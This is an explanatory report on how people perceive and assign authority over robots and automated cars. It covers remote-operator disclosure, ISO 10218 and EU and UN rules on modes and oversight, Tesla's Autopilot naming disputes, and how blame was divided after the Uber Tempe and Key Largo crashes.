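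Yamamoto and colleagues studied how people's impressions of a robot depend on who is said to be controlling it. Thirty-six people, nearly all of them engineering students, used a text chat to ask a wheeled robot with an arm to fetch a pen. Each person did this once in each of three versions. In the remote version, they chatted with an operator in another room. In the autonomous version, they chatted with the robot. In the mixed version, the robot drove to the table and then openly asked the operator for help picking up the pen.

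The researchers told the participants which version they were getting, but the robot's movements were almost the same in all three. In the "remote" version, it actually drove itself while the operator pretended to steer. In the "autonomous" version, the operator secretly marked the pen that it should pick up. Afterwards, participants ranked the three versions:

| Average rank (1 is highest, 3 is lowest) | Remote | Autonomous | Mixed |
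|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity for the robot | 2.44 | 1.47 | 2.08 |
| Robot's intelligence | 2.44 | 1.53 | 2.03 |
| Sense of security | 1.75 | 2.47 | 1.83 |

People liked the robot best when they thought it was acting alone, but they also felt least secure with it then. Both differences from the remote version were statistically significant. The robot did nearly the same thing each time, so its movements can't explain the differences. They may be due to the robot being labelled autonomous or remote, or to the conversation, because participants chatted with a person in one version and with software in another.

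The researchers didn't ask participants whether they believed what they had been told, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people can detect an operator. Two earlier studies that Yamamoto and colleagues summarise suggest that people's impressions are an unreliable way to tell whether an operator is in control. In one, people talking with an operator through a robot still felt the operator's presence when the researchers inserted automated dialogue. In the other, people who talked with or touched a remotely controlled robot tended to feel that they were dealing with the robot itself, even if they knew about the operator in advance.

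### What disclosure costs

The ranking gives companies a commercial reason to keep quiet about operators, because a robot that people believe to be autonomous seems cleverer and more likeable. But the same people felt safer with a human involved, so disclosing this need not put customers off. The mixed version may be the best compromise, because it was about as reassuring as the remote one and participants rated it clearly friendlier straight after each session.

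Reassuring robotaxi riders that "remote assistance is available" can also mislead them. A rider may picture somebody watching the road, ready to brake, which Waymo's agents don't do. This would replace a false belief about the car's authority with one about the remote person's. Any such message should therefore include what the remote person can't do.

It makes more sense to tell riders about a request for remote advice when they are likely to wonder what is going on than to announce every request. For example, if the car has been stationary for ten seconds without an obvious reason, it could tell them, "Waiting for advice from a remote assistant. The car is still driving itself, and the assistant can't brake." The exchanges last seconds, and the car usually resolves the problem before anyone answers, so riders would soon ignore a light that came on each time. Direct remote driving, as at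 Tesla, is rare and more serious, so riders should be told every time, before the car moves.

Passengers need a separate notice about cameras inside the vehicle. Motional told Markey that its agents can't see or hear inside the cabin. Waymo's agents sometimes check whether a car is occupied or clean, which suggests that they can see inside.

Companies also worry about security. Nuro told Markey that publishing details of its operations could create vulnerabilities. This is a good reason not to publish network designs or staff procedures, but an attacker would not be helped by riders knowing that a remote person is answering a question, or by a yearly figure for remote help requests per thousand miles.

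Without such figures, the public may learn how much a service depends on remote help only when something fails. During a large power cut in San Francisco, many robotaxis stopped in the middle of busy streets. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* took this as a sign that Waymo's cars rely heavily on their internet connection, but Waymo says they can find a place to pull over without one. Drivers stuck behind the robotaxis could not tell whether the cars had lost contact with their remote staff, were waiting in a queue for an answer, or could not interpret the dark traffic lights.

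## What do standards and laws require, and who answers when authority was unclear?

Rules on industrial robots, machinery and automated cars often require a machine to keep its modes separate and to show which one is active. Few require anyone to check that people understand what they see. After an accident, most of the blame tends to fall on the person at the controls, but in 2025 a Florida jury assigned a third of the blame for a crash to the car's manufacturer.

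### One commander at a time

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself and replaces the 2011 edition. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public, so it does not protect a pedestrian beside a delivery robot.

Under the new edition, ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, workers should choose the robot's mode with a selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch. Each position should be easy to identify and allow only one mode. The modes are automatic, in which the robot follows its program, and manual at either reduced or high speed. A worker can turn the key to manual, pocket it and walk up to the robot knowing that nobody can switch it back. Manufacturers may use access codes instead, but these give less protection because several people may know the same code.

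Even after a mode is chosen, more than one source may be able to command the robot. For example, while a worker teaches the robot a new movement with a handheld control called a pendant, a colleague at the desk may have a start button, and the computer that runs the production line may also be able to start the robot. The standard deals with this through a "single point of control". Under the 2011 edition, while somebody was controlling the robot with a pendant, no other source could start a movement or change who had control.

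| Command while the worker has pendant control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Worker moves the robot with the pendant | Robot moves |
| Colleague presses start at the desk | None |
| Production computer sends a start signal | None |
| Colleague presses the emergency stop | Robot stops |

The worker doesn't need a display to know who can start the robot, because competing commands have no effect. In Chiou and colleagues' search experiment, by contrast, the operator and the software could undo each other's choices, and repeatedly did.

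The 2025 edition lists single point of control among the robot's safety functions, which must meet requirements for performance and fault detection. According to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, the edition also adds a clause on local control, remote control and single point of control.

Blocking competing commands doesn't protect someone who misunderstands what the one remaining source of control is doing. The die-casting worker who died in Michigan may have thought that the robot had finished. If so, the robot could have caused the death just by continuing its own program, without interference from a second person or computer.

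ISO standards are voluntary, but this one now has legal weight in Europe. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, reports that the EU listed both parts as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. Regulators presume that a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A table in ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition, matches the clause on modes to the Directive's requirement on selecting modes, and the clause on single point of control to its requirement on control devices. If a machine has several control positions, the Directive requires that using one prevent the use of the others, except to stop the machine. In *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, Universal Robots expects the old edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027.

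### European duties to explain and oversee

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Directive on 20 January 2027. It keeps the rule about mode selectors and adds a requirement for machines that learn or work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, these machines must communicate to their operators what they are going to do and why, in a way the operators can understand.

This is probably the closest EU law comes to requiring a robot to make its authority visible. But a warehouse robot that announced "Going to shelf 12 for the next order" would seem to comply, even though a worker in its path still wouldn't know whether it would wait for them. The law also requires this explanation only for operators, not for passers-by.

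The same regulation lets the remote supervisor of a driverless mobile machine use the supervisory function only to receive information, stop or start the machine, and move it to a safe position. This limit is much clearer than the line between advising and deciding in the dispute over Waymo's remote staff, though it applies to machines such as warehouse trucks and not to cars.

The EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee "high-risk" AI systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these rules to AI safety components in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers will need to check the current text to know which date applies.

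A separate duty in the Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, is to let people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act has no matching duty to reveal that a person is operating a robot, which is what someone with a remotely operated humanoid in the bedroom would want to know. (Privacy law may still require a notice if the operator can see through the cameras.)

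For medical robots, the most relevant rules concern the design process more than the display. The international usability standard for medical devices, IEC 62366-1, requires manufacturers to identify mistakes in use that could cause harm and to test the interface with users. This should catch a pedal that controls a different instrument from the one the surgeon has in mind, if the manufacturer thinks of that mistake. The standard doesn't prescribe how to show which instrument is active.

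### Displays and handovers in cars

Two United Nations regulations cover the systems discussed so far. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, deals with driver assistance, where the driver must watch the road. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, deals with automated lane keeping on motorways, where the system drives until it hands back control.

| | Regulation 171 (assistance) | Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) |
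|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | Driver, throughout | System, until the driver takes over |
| What the display must show | Whether the system is on standby or active | Whether the system is active, including a signal the driver can notice in peripheral vision |
| If the driver doesn't respond | Escalating warnings, then the car stops | Escalating warnings, then the car stops |

The handover in Regulation 157 resembles the procedure pilots use. To hand over control, the system makes a "transition demand" with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and it escalates the demand within four seconds. It keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does nothing, it may begin to bring the car to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. The regulation therefore makes clear who is driving during the demand and what happens if the driver doesn't respond.

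Regulation 157 also requires a recorder that stores when the system was on and how each period ended, for example through the driver's steering or braking. Ford's data from the San Antonio crash did not show who had made each mode change. Regulation 157 did not apply to that car, because the United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations and the regulation does not cover Level 2 systems like Ford's.

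### Product names

Drivers begin forming beliefs about a car before they see its display. Regulation 171 forbids manufacturers from misleading customers about what an assistance system can do. California has gone furthest in the United States, with a state law that since 2023 has banned names and advertising that would lead a reasonable person to think a partly automated car is autonomous.

California's case against Tesla rested on state rules against misleading advertising by licensed manufacturers and dealers. The state concluded that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla's website had also described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. Electrek's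 *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling, which found that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

The department softened the penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to fix the problem. Tesla avoided a suspension by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". A week after the announcement, Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* that Tesla had asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the order.

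Buyers have had less success with class actions. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California sue as a group over the company's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

The name itself may confuse drivers, but this is less certain than the ruling might suggest. In a Florida lawsuit over an Autopilot crash, Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, conceded that she had no scientific study showing that "Autopilot" confused users. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. A 2019 IIHS survey provides better evidence. It gave about 2,000 drivers the names of five Level 2 systems without their makers. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared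 with at most about a third for any other name.

NHTSA also concluded that the name was misleading, and noted that other companies tended to use words like "assist". Changing it seems worthwhile because it is so easy. But even an accurate name conveys only a little about authority. Drivers can learn from "Supervised" that they must watch the road, but not which things the car won't brake for.

### What the rules leave open

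Schreiter and colleagues point out that ISO 10218 and the American standard for driverless industrial vehicles offer little guidance on turning the required information into signals people can read. The contents page of the 2025 robot standard gives the same impression, since the clause on status indication and warning devices takes up less than a page and an annex on measuring how hard a robot can press takes up eight.

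The difference makes sense because force is easier to measure than users' understanding. A laboratory can push a robot against a sensor and measure the force in newtons. No comparable test exists for whether users understand from a light that the robot will move unless they object, and a committee that chose a colour without such a test might make a bad signal compulsory. A standard could require manufacturers to ask new users who is in charge and publish how many got it wrong, rather than specify a signal.

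The rules also cover one machine and one kind of person at a time. A delivery robot might leave a warehouse governed by machinery law, cross a pavement governed by local rules and enter a hospital. Its authority over the people around it could change each time it enters a new setting, and the robot would not be required to tell them.

### Blame for crashes that drivers could hardly avoid

When authority is unclear, people tend to blame the driver. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 licensed drivers online and gave each of them one of five stories. In every story, the car had been driving itself for a long time when it encountered a situation it didn't recognise and signalled the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn failed to, and the car crashed.

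The stories differed only in Robyn's behaviour. In one, Robyn was paying full attention. In the others, Robyn had either chosen to do something else (looking for a podcast or reading the news) or drifted into thoughts about dinner or a holiday. Participants rated how aware Robyn was, how able Robyn was to take control, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were. The averages below are derived from the study's published regression model.

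| Approximate average (0–100) | Attentive driver | Briefly distracted | Distracted for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | 81 | 38 | 31 |
| Ability to take control | 75 | 45 | 37 |
| Driver's responsibility | 73 | 82 | 90 |

Participants recognised that a distracted driver was much less able to prevent the crash, but they held that driver more responsible. The difference in responsibility between short and long distractions could be chance. They rated the car's responsibility about 65 points below the driver's and the manufacturer's about 56 points below the driver's, and neither rating rose when the driver was less able to act.

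It is reasonable to blame someone who decided to read the news at the wheel, since they made themselves unable to respond. Beckers and colleagues have a stronger argument about daydreaming, because people's minds wander when they supervise a machine and rarely have to intervene, so the automation helps cause the lapse. Yet participants blamed the daydreamers about as much as the readers. Blaming them that much violates Flemisch and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed ability.

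The study has some weaknesses. Participants may have read the question "To what extent is each actor responsible for the accident?" as one about the law, under which the driver is usually responsible. Half were 25 or younger, and 201 of the 250 rarely or never drove a partly automated car. The researchers also didn't tell participants how hard it is to supervise automation. The few who mentioned human limits in their comments blamed the driver less, so explaining this difficulty might change people's minds, but the study didn't test that.

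### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

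A crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a hard case for this idea. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and it gave no warning until the last fifth of a second. The operator behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

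Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and she could have braked, so she was not an innocent scapegoat. But Uber had chosen the software, the warnings and the practice of leaving one person to supervise alone for hours. Vasquez, the person nearest the failure, answered for it in criminal court, while Uber, which had designed the job, did not. Elish's metaphor is most useful for spotting this kind of imbalance. It can't establish how much blame an operator deserves, and it is a poor reason to excuse operators who ignore a task they can do.

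### How a jury divided the fault in Key Largo

A civil court divided the blame differently after a crash in Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. The cruise control would not exceed 45 mph on that kind of road, so he pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph while the car kept steering. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were beside it. She died and he was badly hurt.

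According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on, and knew that the car would not stop for signs. But he also testified that he thought it would stop for a parked car, and he was wrong about that.

It would have been hard for him to work out. Pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control but left the steering on. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. The next alert, also visual, came when Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact. The car had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it did not sound a warning or brake. Six years later, the two sides had the data from the car and expert witnesses,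 but they still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking.

Both sides had other evidence. In three months, the car had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and switch it on again. Tesla had records of these lockouts but did not restrict him further. Its manual limited automatic steering to highways and other limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on a country road with junctions and pedestrians.

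Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was alone to blame for a fatal Model S crash, but Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), she reasoned that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also thought drivers might find it hard to find the risks in a manual on a touchscreen.

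In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla must pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). More than four-fifths of the total is punishment for Tesla's conduct and has little to do with its share of the fault.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

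Other juries may decide differently. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not to blame. The victims in Key Largo were not using the car and had never seen its warnings or agreed to supervise it, which makes it harder to argue that they had accepted the risk.

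### Meaningful human control

Courts divide responsibility after the harm. The idea of meaningful human control is meant to help designers get it right beforehand. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, as Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, recount. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which George and colleagues apply to cars:

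- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace responsibility for that behaviour to at least one person. In the original version, this person must understand what the system can do and recognise that they are answerable for it.

A wheelchair that stops before hitting a doorpost tracks its rider's wish not to be hurt. If it also stops at a curtain that the rider wants to push through, it fails to track the rider's reasons, even though its sensors are working normally. The condition is harder to apply when relevant people's reasons conflict, for example, when a driver wants to go faster but a regulator wants the car to keep to the speed limit.

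Based on the facts in the court's order, the Tesla in Key Largo failed the tracking condition because it detected several things that would make almost any driver stop, but kept going. The tracing condition is harder to judge. McGee recognised that he was answerable but misunderstood what the car would do. Tesla's engineers understood the car much better, but the company maintained that the driver was answerable. The jury could divide the fault between them afterwards, but nobody that night clearly met both parts of the condition by understanding the car and accepting responsibility for it.

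Tracing is also easy to satisfy on paper. A company could name a supervisor, have them sign a description of the system and give them a stop button, then assign them 40 robots to watch. Responsibility would lead back to a trained person who had accepted it but could not realistically act on it. Designers should therefore check whether the supervisor knows their duty and has time to notice a problem and act.

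### Is a clear duty on the user enough?

The main argument for making the user responsible is certainty. A driver who must always watch the road doesn't have to work out which of several modes excuses them from it. Police officers and insurers know whom to approach, and victims can claim compensation without first hiring an expert to analyse software. The rule also discourages people from relying on driver assistance as if it could drive the car alone. Tesla, challenging the verdict, argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The three attorneys general added that excessive punitive damages would discourage useful innovation. A bill in Florida's senate would have limited the liability of companies that make driver assistance systems, but it stalled in committee in March 2026.

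Critics reply that the rule gives people responsibility without authority they can use. A driver may have the right to overrule the car but not notice in time that they need to. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues place Tesla's Autopilot in an "unsafe valley" between Level 2 and Level 3, where drivers have trouble keeping the car under control. NHTSA similarly criticized Autopilot for a mismatch between "weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning that the car did a lot of the driving but did little to make sure the driver was watching.

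Both sides are partly right because they address different uncertainties. A clear duty settles who should be watching, but as McGee's testimony shows, a driver can understand that duty and still not know what the machine is about to do. If a manufacturer can pass all the blame to such a driver, it also has less reason to fix a confusing design, even though no one else can fix it.

The duty on the user therefore makes most sense alongside a duty on the manufacturer, as in the Florida verdict. The drawbacks are cost, delay and uncertainty. The victims' families waited more than six years for a verdict.

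Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible when a car drives itself. The government plans to bring it fully into force in 2027. While an approved self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a company will be responsible instead. The person becomes responsible again after they receive a request to take over and have had enough time to respond. The Act also restricts marketing that could confuse people about whether a car can drive itself.

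This gives users the certainty that defenders of a clear duty want, and it matches responsibility more closely to ability. But it also makes the display more important, because a driver who thinks the self-driving feature is on when the car has only lane keeping will wrongly believe that they are immune.
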